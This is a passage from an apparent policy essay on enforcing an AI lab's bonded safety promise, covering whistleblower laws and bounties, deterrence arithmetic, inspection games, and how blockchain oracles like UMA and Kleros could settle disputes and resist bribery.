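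Research on corporate fraud gives good reason to take employees' reports seriously. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the higher rate. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job changed significantly as a result.

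Later work comes closer to isolating the effect of money. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used US court decisions that had made whistleblowing more lucrative in some regions than in others. Where the expected rewards rose, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share of the suits ended in settlements, so the extra suits were not all baseless. In 2014, UK financial regulators had told Parliament that they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The newer research considerably weakens that argument, but all of it concerns fraud, where investigators can usually trace the money, and none of it covers AI labs.

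### What protects an AI employee now

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use this case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to argue that ordinary whistleblower laws suit AI badly. Most of those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI staff come from conduct that is legal.

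California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects reports of "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for instance by departing from its own framework. It is therefore wider than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they object that it protects safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Lab A could help its employees by copying the bonded promise into its published framework, so that breaking the promise would also break the law.

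Federal protection is still only a proposal. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment more likely to reach a vote.

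The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The directive requires companies and authorities to set up reporting channels and normally to give feedback within three months, but it does not require them to pay the people who report.

These laws mostly protect reports to a manager or a public authority. The directive also covers public disclosure, but only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger. Probably none of them would protect an employee who sent Lab A's training logs to a smart contract or a crowd of token holders. An agreement that relied on insiders' evidence would have to accept it through a regulator or offer its own protections.

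### Could the contract pay a bounty?

Suppose the agreement pays 10% of the bond, $50 million, to the first person who proves that Lab A broke its promise. That is 25 times what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The money is already in escrow, whereas the SEC can pay whistleblowers only out of what it collects. In 2025, one whistleblower who had significantly advanced an SEC investigation received nothing because nothing had been collected.

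A blockchain can pay an account without revealing the owner's name, and cryptography can let someone prove they are on a list of Lab A's employees without showing which one they are. The evidence they submit is more likely to identify them. If six people could open a training log, the lab has six suspects, and it can narrow them down by circulating slightly different versions of a document. The payment is also visible to everyone on the ledger, so a sudden fortune would be hard to explain. The SEC lets people report anonymously through a lawyer and asks for their identity before it pays. Lab A's agreement could do the same, though that would require trusting the lawyer.

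Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. Logs that prove a breach may also show a rival how to train the model, and nobody can remove them from a public ledger. US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who publish them for a bounty. A contract has an advantage over a statute here because the lab is a party to it. Lab A could agree in advance that any employee may give relevant records to one named recipient, who must keep them secret, and waive its right to sue the employee for doing so. Only a hash of the evidence would go on the ledger. Lab A's willingness to sign such a waiver would also be informative, because AI companies allegedly use restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection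 Act*.

A prize of $50 million would also attract forgers, and AI makes a convincing training log easy to produce. Lab A could guard against this by publishing a hash of its logs every day, since a forger could not then add a page without changing the hash. But a dishonest lab would publish hashes of doctored logs, and an honest insider's copy would then fail to match. The recipient would have to look for other support, such as chip invoices or a second witness, and somebody other than the insider would still have to reach the verdict.

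An insider could even cause the breach. Lab A's rule counts a trial with ten customers as a release, so one employee with the right password could grant ten people access and then report it for the reward. The SEC reduces awards for people who took part in the misconduct, as it did four times in 2025. A contract could deny such people any award, but that would require identifying them, which conflicts with the promise of anonymity.

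The SEC pays a percentage, so an award can grow with the fraud, which tempts an insider to wait. Lab A's bounty is fixed, so a larger breach doesn't raise it, but the employee still has to wait until there is a breach. Someone who learns in May that Lab A plans to release an untested model in June earns nothing by stopping the release, but $50 million by keeping quiet until it happens and then reporting it. A smaller payment for proof of preparations would help, although Lab A could say that it had meant to run the test. Paying only the first reporter also discourages delay when several people know. For a lone witness, the agreement could reduce the bounty for each week of silence. The SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025, but it has staff to judge what is reasonable.

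The lab's simplest defence is to outbid the bounty. Lab A could pay one witness $60 million and still lose far less than its whole bond. Each additional witness would also need at least $50 million to stay quiet, because any of them could claim that much by reporting first, so silencing ten would cost as much as the whole bond. Witnesses who doubted they would collect the bounty would accept less. If they put their chance at one in five, $10 million each would be enough, and Lab A could silence 50 for the same total. It could also disguise the bribe as a generous grant of shares that vests after June 2028. The agreement could require Lab A to disclose unusual payments to staff who worked on the model, but it would then depend again on the lab's own report.

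If Lab A learned that an inquiry was about to expose it, it might also try to recover part of its penalty by having a friendly employee file first and share the $50 million. This would cut its loss to $450 million. The SEC rejects information that arrives only after investigators have asked about the subject, and the agreement could adopt the same rule. The rule would not stop a lab that acted before investigators asked, but a loss of $450 million would still exceed the $300 million Lab A gained from the breach.

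## How large must the penalty be to make lying unprofitable?

Lab A's $500 million bond outweighs its $300 million gain from a breach only if the check is reliable enough. A lab that broke its promise would also lie about it, so a bond large enough to deter the breach makes the lie unprofitable too. The bond's required size depends on how often the check detects a breach and how often it wrongly flags a lab that kept its promise.

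### The deterrence condition

Let $G$ be what the lab gains from a breach and $B$ the size of its bond. The check catches a breach with probability $p$ and wrongly condemns an honest lab with probability $f$. The lab keeps $G$ even when it loses the bond. A lab that cares only about its average result compares two figures:

$$\text{break the promise: } G - pB \qquad\qquad \text{keep the promise: } -fB$$

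It keeps the promise if $-fB$ is at least as large as $G - pB$. Adding $pB$ to both sides gives the condition for deterrence:

$$(p - f)B \ge G$$

For Lab A, $G/B$ is 300/500, so $p - f$ must be at least 0.6. The check must catch at least 60% of breaches if it never condemns an honest lab, and at least 62% if it condemns 2% of honest labs.

If the check catches only 40% of breaches and wrongly condemns 2% of honest labs, Lab A gains $100 million on average by breaking its promise and loses $10 million on average by keeping it. To remove the temptation, the bond would have to be about $789 million ($300 million divided by 0.38). An honest lab would then lose an average of about $16 million per check.

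| Breaches caught | Honest labs condemned | Bond needed | Honest lab's average loss per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $300 million | Nothing |
| 90% | 2% | $341 million | $7 million |
| 40% | 2% | $789 million | $16 million |
| 40% | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 10% | 2% | $3.75 billion | $75 million |
| 10% | 10% | No bond is enough | Depends on the bond |

Missed breaches and false alarms weaken deterrence equally, since catching one fewer breach in a hundred lowers $p - f$ by as much as condemning one more honest lab in a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as the standard result in the economics of law enforcement. False alarms weaken deterrence because a lab that may lose its bond even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating.

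A 40% chance of losing the bond is not especially pessimistic, because $p$ covers every step from the breach to the penalty. An inspector has to examine the right release, find the breach, report it truthfully and on time, and convince whoever settles disputes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, Lab A loses its bond in 41% of cases.

Existing enforcement often does much worse. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to fines. That figure is not an estimate of $p$, since some of the companies investigated had done nothing wrong and some offenders were never investigated. But if $p$ were that low, Lab A's bond would have to be about $23 billion even with no false alarms. For training compute, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the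 US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

A low chance of detection matters less when the penalty is much larger than the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example under India's data-protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a failure could bring a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational losses of 1 billion. A 3% chance of incurring both is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Lab A's bond is less than twice its gain, so the check on Lab A has to be far more reliable.

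Under the formula, inspecting rarely and demanding a huge bond seems to be a cheap solution. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about fines in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that a higher fine with a lower chance of detection can deter just as well and saves money on enforcement.

A larger bond means that an honest lab loses more if it is wrongly condemned. The 40% and 2% could come from an inspector who examines half of all releases, catches 80% of the breaches among them and wrongly condemns 4% of the honest ones. If the inspector examined only one release in ten, the bond would have to rise to $3.9 billion. An honest lab would still lose an average of $16 million per release, because false alarms would be rarer, but a single false alarm would cost it $3.9 billion. Inspecting fewer releases would not make some other errors rarer, such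 as a hacker tricking the contract into seizing the bond.

### The inspection game

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but an inspector chooses how often to look, and that choice depends on how often labs cheat. Game theorists call this the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which an inspection always finds a breach and never raises a false alarm. Suppose inspecting Lab A costs the inspector $2 million, and finding a breach is worth $20 million to the inspector.

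| | The inspector inspects | The inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A breaks its promise | Lab loses $200 million; inspector gains $18 million | Lab gains $300 million; inspector gets nothing |
| Lab A keeps its promise | Lab gets nothing; inspector loses $2 million | Neither gains or loses |

If Lab A always complied, the inspector would stop paying for inspections. Lab A would then cheat, the inspector would come back, and Lab A would comply again. In the only stable outcome, both act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

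If the inspector checks a share $y$ of releases, cheating earns the lab $G - yB$ on average and complying earns nothing. The two are equal when $y = G/B$, or 60%. If the lab cheats on a share $x$ of releases, an inspection that costs $k$ and pays a reward $r$ for a breach earns the inspector $xr - k$ on average. Staying away earns nothing, so the two are equal when $x = k/r$, or 10%:

$$\text{inspection rate} = \frac{G}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{cheating rate} = \frac{k}{r}$$

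The size of the bond affects only the inspection rate. Doubling it to $1 billion halves inspections to 30% and leaves cheating at 10%, so the share of releases with an undetected breach rises from 4% to 7%. A larger bond deters labs at first, but the inspector then finds no breaches and inspects less until cheating is profitable again. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied this reasoning to criminals and the police.

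Cheaper inspections or a larger reward for finding a breach would reduce cheating. If the inspector received 10% of any bond Lab A lost, doubling the bond from $500 million to $1 billion would raise the reward from $50 million to $100 million and cut cheating from 4% to 2%. But the inspector would also profit from condemning an honest lab, which would probably increase false alarms.

Other researchers dispute Tsebelis's conclusion. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using empirical findings and found that harsher punishment may affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. Heavy penalties and penalties barely above the gain from crime were both very effective at driving out crime, while those in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty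 did not matter.

A handful of AI labs deciding about a few large releases don't much resemble a population whose members copy one another over many rounds, so the simulation is weak evidence about Lab A. The exact 10% cheating rate is also weak evidence. The more dependable lesson is that a larger bond can fail to deter lying if the inspector responds by inspecting less.

### Committing to random inspections

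The inspector in this game eases off because it decides afresh each time. Under inspector leadership, it announces an inspection rate in advance and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which builds on work by Maschler from 1966, describes a "roulette wheel" that determines whether each inspection takes place.

If the agreement commits to inspecting 61% of releases, a breach costs Lab A $5 million on average and keeping the promise costs nothing, so Lab A complies every time. Inspections rise only from 60% to 61%, but cheating falls from 10% to zero. With a $1 billion bond, inspecting 31% of releases would be enough, so a larger bond now reduces the inspections needed without bringing back cheating.

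A human inspector would struggle to keep this commitment. When every lab complies, each $2 million inspection finds nothing, so an agency short of money would be tempted to skip some, and labs can anticipate this. A smart contract can hold the inspection money in escrow, randomly decide whether to inspect each release, and pay for the inspections it selects. If the code contains no way to cancel, nobody can skip an inspection to save the fee.

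Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, prove that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit to a strategy first, in full view of the others. Being able to commit this way is an advantage of automation, even if the program contains no information about AI. A law could also fix an inspection rate, but a later government could cut the inspection budget.

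The draw that decides whether a release is inspected has to come after the release. Lab A may know that the inspection rate is 61%, but if it knew beforehand that a particular release would not be inspected, it could cheat on that one without being caught. Because the inspection comes after the release, the inspector would examine records that Lab A had to preserve.

The escrow also needs enough money to inspect every release. In von Stengel's model, the lab can count the inspections. If the contract could pay for only one inspection across two releases, it would do best to inspect the first with probability 37.5%. Lab A would comply on the first release. If that release was inspected, Lab A would break its promise on the second without risk, because no inspection would be left. Von Stengel proves that, in general, the lab complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out. For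 ten releases, an escrow of $20 million would prevent this, and the contract could return any unspent money.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) found that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector's commitment leads to legal behaviour even when inspections produce false alarms. If inspections catch 80% of breaches and wrongly condemn 4% of honest releases, the inspector would have to examine 79% of releases for a $500 million bond to make lying unprofitable.

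Whoever sets the inspection rate must want deterrence more than income. Lin and colleagues modelled an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model on request. The auditor valued both compliance and income from fines, and by that measure it always did better when it announced how much it would inspect. But when it gave enough weight to income, it announced fewer inspections than it would have carried out had it kept the amount secret, and compliance got worse. In Lab A's agreement, the parties should calculate the rate from the deterrence condition rather than let whoever collects the bond choose it, though they would still depend on the inspector's honesty.

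### What a lab can afford

A leading lab could afford a $500 million bond. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and generated $3.9 billion in cash from its operations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, or more than $500 million every three days, although it made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

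The same sum would have been 11% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) puts at nearly $4.6 billion. A bond fixed in dollars can therefore lose most of its deterrent effect within a year, so it would be better to set the bond as a share of revenue.

Legal penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while Barclays paid about $450 million over LIBOR and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would have been about $138 million, and 3% of a full year's revenue at the latest pace would be about $2 billion. But a regulator has to win its case before it can collect a fine, whereas a bond is already in escrow. Lin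 and colleagues also note that many EU data-protection fines later shrank significantly.

The gain from a breach grows with the company too. If releasing a model a few weeks early added 10% to a $17 billion quarter, $G$ could be as much as $1.7 billion. With $p - f$ at 0.38, the bond would have to be about $4.5 billion, more cash than Anthropic's operations generated in half a year. A lab that expected the winner of a race to dominate the industry might value its lead at $100 billion, which would require a bond of $263 billion. A lab can't post more than it owns or can borrow. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining wrongdoers up to their full wealth before considering prison, which a smart contract cannot impose.

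### Harm that money cannot repair

The deterrence condition sets the bond by what the lab gains. Polinsky and Shavell's basic rule for fines instead divides the harm done to others by the probability of detection. If an untested release carried a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, a penalty that applied only after a disaster would have to be at least $100 billion. A penalty for every untested release would have to reflect only the average harm of $1 billion, which comes to $2.5 billion if the chance of detection is 40%. Lab A's bond is the second, smaller kind of penalty, because Lab A loses it for skipping the test whether or not anyone gets hurt.

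Even $2.5 billion would cover only a fortieth of the damage if the disaster happened, and no payment could undo the deaths. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns of "existential risks to society". *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company also warns of liabilities that insurance may not cover. Against harm on that scale, a bond is useful only if it deters the breach. It may not deter a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe or overestimates its chance of escaping detection.

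### Honest labs and reputation

Large bonds can also keep out labs that would have kept their promises. With a 2% false-alarm rate, an honest lab would have an 18% chance of losing a bond at least once in ten checks. If Lab A's funds cost it 5% a year, locking up $789 million for the 18 months of its agreement would also cost $59 million, less any interest the escrow earned. A start-up might be unable to raise the money, so an industry-wide requirement could protect the largest companies from competition.

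A bond too small to deter cheating can still help outsiders tell which labs intend to cheat. With a $500 million bond and a 40% chance of detection, a lab that intends to cheat expects to lose $200 million by signing, while an honest lab expects to lose $10 million to false alarms. If signing brought in $100 million of extra business, only the honest lab would sign.

Reputation adds to the penalty. If $L$ is the business a lab would lose after a finding against it, the condition becomes:

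$$(p - f)(B + L) \ge G$$

Lab A's $500 million bond would then be enough, even with 40% detection and 2% false alarms, if a finding also cost it $289 million in lost business. A loss of that size is plausible for a large lab. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so they averaged more than $1.6 billion each. A lab that hopes to sign more agreements also has future business to protect.

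But customers might prefer a better model to a lab with a clean record, and a wrongly condemned lab would lose just as much business. Reputation also matters least when the temptation to lie is greatest, because a lab that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to worry about what customers will think of it in five years.

Raising the bond can weaken deterrence, because Lab A would have more reason to bribe or mislead whoever reports on it. If raising it from $500 million to $789 million led to enough bribery to cut the chance of detection from 40% to 25%, $(p - f)B$ would fall from $190 million to about $181 million. Lab A would then have slightly less reason to keep its promise, despite having put up $289 million more.

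## How do bonded claims and token-holder votes settle a disputed fact?

If Lab A knows in advance who will report on it, it could try to bribe them. An optimistic oracle lets anyone act as the reporter by posting a claim about the facts and backing it with a bond. A smart contract accepts the claim as true unless someone challenges it within a set time, called the challenge window. Only challenged claims go to a vote. The best-known optimistic oracle is UMA, which runs on Ethereum and issues a cryptocurrency, also called UMA, whose holders can vote. Polymarket uses the oracle to settle all its bets except those on short-term price movements.

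### From claim to verdict

Suppose Lab A's agreement used UMA. Early in 2028 someone, most likely Lab A itself, would post the compliance claim "Lab A did not breach the rule". With the settings that Polymarket describes in its documentation, the process would run as follows:

1. The claimant puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the claim. If nobody does, the contract accepts it, and the claimant gets the bond back with a reward.
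3. A challenger has to put up a bond of the same size. After one challenge, someone can post a fresh claim. If that claim also meets a challenge, the question goes to a vote.
4. Anyone can post evidence in UMA's chat channels for the next 24 to 48 hours.
5. People who have staked UMA tokens, meaning that they have deposited them with the system, vote over two days. On the first day each voter publishes only a hash of the vote combined with a secret random number. On the second day the voters disclose both, and the program checks them against the hash.
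6. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Whoever posted the losing claim or challenge forfeits the bond. Voters who backed another answer, or did not vote, lose a little of their stake to those who backed the winner.

Taking away a bond or stake in this way is called slashing. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never reach a vote. Polymarket estimates that an unchallenged claim settles in about two hours and a disputed one in four to six days.

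The winner of a dispute gets only half of the loser's bond. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives an example in which each side puts up $10,000, the winner collects $15,000 and UMA keeps the other $5,000. If the winner took the whole bond, a dishonest claimant who expected a challenge could first challenge their own claim from a second account and lose nothing.

A vote can also end without an answer. UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting system introduced in 2023, in which a question moves to another round if no answer reaches 65%, and voters can delete it after four such failures. Anyone with slightly more than 35% of the stake could therefore prevent a verdict on Lab A. The contract would need a rule for that outcome, as it does for an evaluator who never files a report.

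### Bonds for a $500 million question

A $750 bond is far too small for Lab A. Let $V$ be what a false claim is worth, $b$ the claimant's bond and $q$ the probability that someone challenges the claim and wins. Lying pays on average if

$$(1-q)V > qb$$

With $V$ at $500 million and $b$ at $750, Lab A would expect to profit from a false claim if it had more than about 1.5 chances in a million of getting away with it. A bond of $5.1 million would be enough to deter this if challengers caught 99% of false claims. If they caught 90%, the bond would have to be about $56 million.

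But every challenger has to match the bond. UMA warns that a very high bond may keep challengers away, and few watchdog groups have $5 million to risk. A successful challenger wins half a bond and an unsuccessful one loses a whole bond, so whatever the bond's size, a challenge pays on average only for someone who is more than two-thirds confident of winning. A researcher who thought it equally likely that Lab A had broken or kept its promise would do better not to challenge, and the contract would then treat the claim as true.

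The parties could set money aside for challengers and allow more than two hours for a challenge. UMA recommends a longer window for cases such as insurance, where payouts are large and rare and people need time to think. For Lab A, the window could run from the start of January 2028 until 31 March, the rule's deadline for evidence.

### Feeds, rising bonds and juries

Some questions need no vote because many sources publish the answer. Chainlink, a network of companies and individuals who supply data to smart contracts, is the main example of a service that reports such answers. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) describes its original design, in which suppliers bid for a job and attach a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. A contract combines their answers into one and records how each supplier performed. Polymarket uses Chainlink for bets on whether the price of bitcoin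 will rise or fall over a period such as an hour. Ten suppliers reporting Lab A's training operations would all repeat the lab's own figure, so combining their answers would not verify it.

In Augur, a betting market that opened on Ethereum in 2018, each challenger has to put up enough money for the new answer to have twice as much behind it as all the other answers combined, so in a two-sided dispute the bonds double each round. If one bond reaches 2.5% of all Augur's tokens, the currency splits, and each holder has to move permanently into either a version of Augur in which the answer is "breach" or one in which it is "no breach". Augur's designers expected traders to keep using the truthful version, which would leave liars with worthless tokens. But Lab A's $500 million can't split with the currency, so the contract would have to follow one version, and someone would have to specify which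 one.

Kleros, a court for smart contracts, draws small juries at random from people who have staked its token. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and the minority's stakes. Each appeal brings in a new jury slightly more than twice the size of the last. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) reports that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, and proposes a similar system with juries of 3, 7, 15 and finally 31.

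Random selection makes it harder to buy a verdict by buying tokens. By Schuh's formula, someone with a quarter of all the stake would control a three-person jury about 16% of the time and a fifteen-person jury less than 2% of the time. Random selection does not stop an attacker from bribing jurors after the draw. If the other side appealed every time, the attacker would need a majority on all four juries, or 30 jurors in total. In Schuh's example, a dispute over a freelancer's $2,000 fee, each juror earns $5 and stands to lose about $200, so the bribes would come to roughly $6,000, which is ample protection for $2,000. To protect $500 million by making bribes cost at least that much, the fee and penalty for each juror would have to total nearly $17 million.

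### Why voters earn money by agreeing

UMA and Kleros reward voters who agree with the majority, because the contract can count votes but can't check whether an answer is true.

The idea comes from SchellingCoin, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in 2014. It takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two of them could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, since they expected the stranger to think of it too. Schelling called such answers focal points. Buterin hoped that the truth would be the focal point for voters who could not consult one another. In the version that Schuh sets out, a voter $i$ who has staked $h_i$ receives

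$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} +\delta h_i & \text{if } i \text{ votes with the majority} \\ -\delta h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the stake at risk. A voter who expects the others to be truthful should therefore be truthful too.

UMA's documentation puts the penalty for a wrong or missed vote at 0.1% of the stake, so a voter with $10,000 staked loses only $10. If a tenth of all staked tokens are on the losing side, a winning voter with $10,000 staked earns about $1.10. These amounts are too small to motivate a day of reading training logs, but they may be enough to get people to look up who won an election.

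### A bribe that costs nothing

The same payment rule makes an unusual bribe possible. Buterin described it in 2015 as the P + epsilon attack, crediting the researcher Andrew Miller. $P$ is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is any small extra amount.

Suppose Lab A has broken its promise and the normal reward is $10. Using an anonymous account, it offers $11 to everyone who votes "no breach", but only if "breach" wins. It puts the money in a smart contract so voters can rely on the offer.

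| A voter's choice | If most others vote "breach" | If most others vote "no breach" |
|---|---|---|
| "Breach" | $10 | Nothing |
| "No breach", without the bribe | Nothing | $10 |
| "No breach", with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

Without the bribe, a voter does best by voting with the majority. With the bribe, "no breach" pays more in both columns, so a voter who cares only about money chooses it without having to guess how others will vote. If everyone reasons this way, "no breach" wins. The bribe was due only if "breach" won, so Lab A gets its money back, and the voters collect their ordinary $10 from the system. Lab A pays only transaction fees and the cost of tying up the bribe money for a few days.

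The attack would fail if just over half the voters chose "breach" and the rest chose "no breach", because the correct answer, "breach", would win and Lab A would have to pay the second group. Voters could plan such a split and share the proceeds, but they would have to trust one another to follow the plan.

UMA's *The power of blind consensus* argues that secret voting makes collusion nearly impossible because nobody knows how anyone else is voting. But as Schuh points out, a voter can prove a vote before the reveal by disclosing the random number used in the hash. A P + epsilon bribe doesn't need this early proof, because it is payable only after everyone has revealed their votes.

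Schuh relies mainly on appeals, which would force Lab A to repeat the attack on larger and larger juries, and on the fall in the staked tokens' value that a corrupt verdict would cause. Appeals help if someone is willing to pay for them. The fall in value is a weaker deterrent, because Lab A need not own any tokens and a voter with a thousandth of the stake suffers the same fall whether or not they take the bribe.

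### Is the truth really the focal point?

Even without bribery, voters might converge on something other than the truth. In *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), Williams and Augur co-founder Peterson object that Schelling's theory concerns people who can't communicate, whereas owners of a cryptocurrency can talk on Reddit and make binding deals through smart contracts. A large enough group that coordinates this way can make the oracle report a falsehood without penalty, because the system rewards the majority whether or not it is right.

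Schuh answers that each juror tries to predict the final verdict, which would come from the largest jury after appeals. If jurors believe that other jurors are better than chance at recognising the truth, their best prediction is the truth. Schuh admits that this holds only if most of the stake belongs to people who have not taken bribes. Schuh also assumes that jurors have some way to recognise the truth.

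When a question is hard, the usual answer may be the easiest to predict. If nine out of ten claims about AI labs ended in "no breach", a voter could earn steady money by always voting "no breach" without reading anything. *ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018) describes an oracle designed with this problem in mind. Voters put down a small stake before the system assigns them a question at random, while certifiers choose their own questions and stake much more. If the voters and certifiers disagree, all the certifiers on that question lose their stakes. Separate reward funds for "true" and "false" outcomes are meant to stop people from giving the same answer to everything.

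Random assignment also makes bribery less efficient. If there were 100 open questions, someone trying to sway Lab A's case would have a 1 in 100 chance of being assigned it on each attempt. But the system needs a steady supply of questions that any voter can answer, and a handful of AI labs would supply only a few, all difficult.

Williams and Peterson would leave it to the oracle's customers to punish voters who lie. Customers pay fees to the token holders, who vote on the answers. After each answer, the next customers decide who lied and drop the liars' tokens from the group that shares the fees. Those tokens then lose value, and if that loss is larger than what the whole group could gain by lying, even a conspiracy of all the voters would lose money. The customers can do this only if they learn the truth, so if Lab A's breach never came to light, they would keep paying the token holders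 who had covered it up.

### Rewarding reports that nobody can check

Economists have looked for ways to get people to report honestly when nobody will ever know the right answer. Their methods might work better with Lab A's employees than with a crowd of strangers.

Suppose two engineers at Lab A, Ana and Ben, have each seen part of the training records. Labs break their safety commitments in 5% of cases. An engineer notices something odd in 80% of the cases with a breach and in 10% of those without. If Ana notices something odd, the probability she assigns to a breach rises from 5% to 30%, and the probability she assigns to Ben having noticed something too rises from 13.5% to 31%. If the agreement paid her for matching Ben's report, she would do best to say "nothing odd", because there is a 69% chance that Ben will say the same. The payment would therefore encourage her to withhold a warning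 that the agreement needs.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, solves this by turning Ana's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she reports something odd, the program enters a 31% forecast that Ben will do so as well. If she reports nothing odd, it enters 11%. It then pays her for the accuracy of the forecast, for example

$$\$100{,}000 \times \left[1-(x-f)^2\right]$$

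where $f$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 if Ben reports something odd and 0 if he does not. If Ben is honest, Ana earns about $78,700 on average by reporting what she saw and $74,700 by hiding it. Honesty would also pay better if she had seen nothing odd.

The program has to know the 5%, the 80% and the 10% in advance, and nobody has such figures for AI labs. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does without them. It asks each person for an answer and for an estimate of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

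$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

If 30% of employees report something odd and the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 15%, that answer scores $\log(30/15) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. If the other 70% report "nothing odd" and the average prediction for that answer was 85%, it scores $\log(70/85)$, or about −0.19. Employees earn a separate score for good predictions. People who have seen a warning sign tend to think such signs are more common than other people do, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the average prediction.

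Both methods assume that people start with the same beliefs about how likely breaches and warning signs are, care only about the payment, and do not coordinate. Prelec's original version also needs a large group, but Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later adapted it for small groups.

Lab A's agreement can't rely on these methods because the people reporting could coordinate their answers. If Ana and Ben agree to say "nothing odd" whatever they have seen, each earns about $98,800 from peer prediction, more than they would earn on average by being honest. They need no bribe from Lab A, and a computer that receives only their two reports can't distinguish collusion from a clean training run. Some later methods compare people's reports across many questions to reduce the gain from always giving the same answer, but Lab A's agreement has only one question. With the Bayesian Truth Serum, colluders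 could all say "nothing odd" while predicting that few people would. This would make their lie look surprisingly common, though the bad predictions would reduce their payments.

The six people with access to a training log probably work together, and all of them may own shares in the lab. An outside bribe would only have to exceed the difference between the pay for an honest report and the pay for a dishonest one, which is about $4,000 for Ana. Even if every report were honest, the agreement would need a rule for turning "Ana saw something odd" into a decision about $500 million.

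### How much stake a vote needs

Since votes reward agreement, their security depends on how expensive it is to control the majority. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, give a condition for this. Let $\pi$ be the manipulation gain, meaning what someone would earn by making the oracle give a false answer, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the vote that decides the result. The total stake $S$ behind the vote has to satisfy

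$$S \ge \frac{\pi}{\alpha}$$

Attackers must control a stake of at least $\alpha S$. If the condition holds, that stake is worth at least $\pi$. If someone then takes the stake away after the attack, the attackers lose at least as much as they gain.

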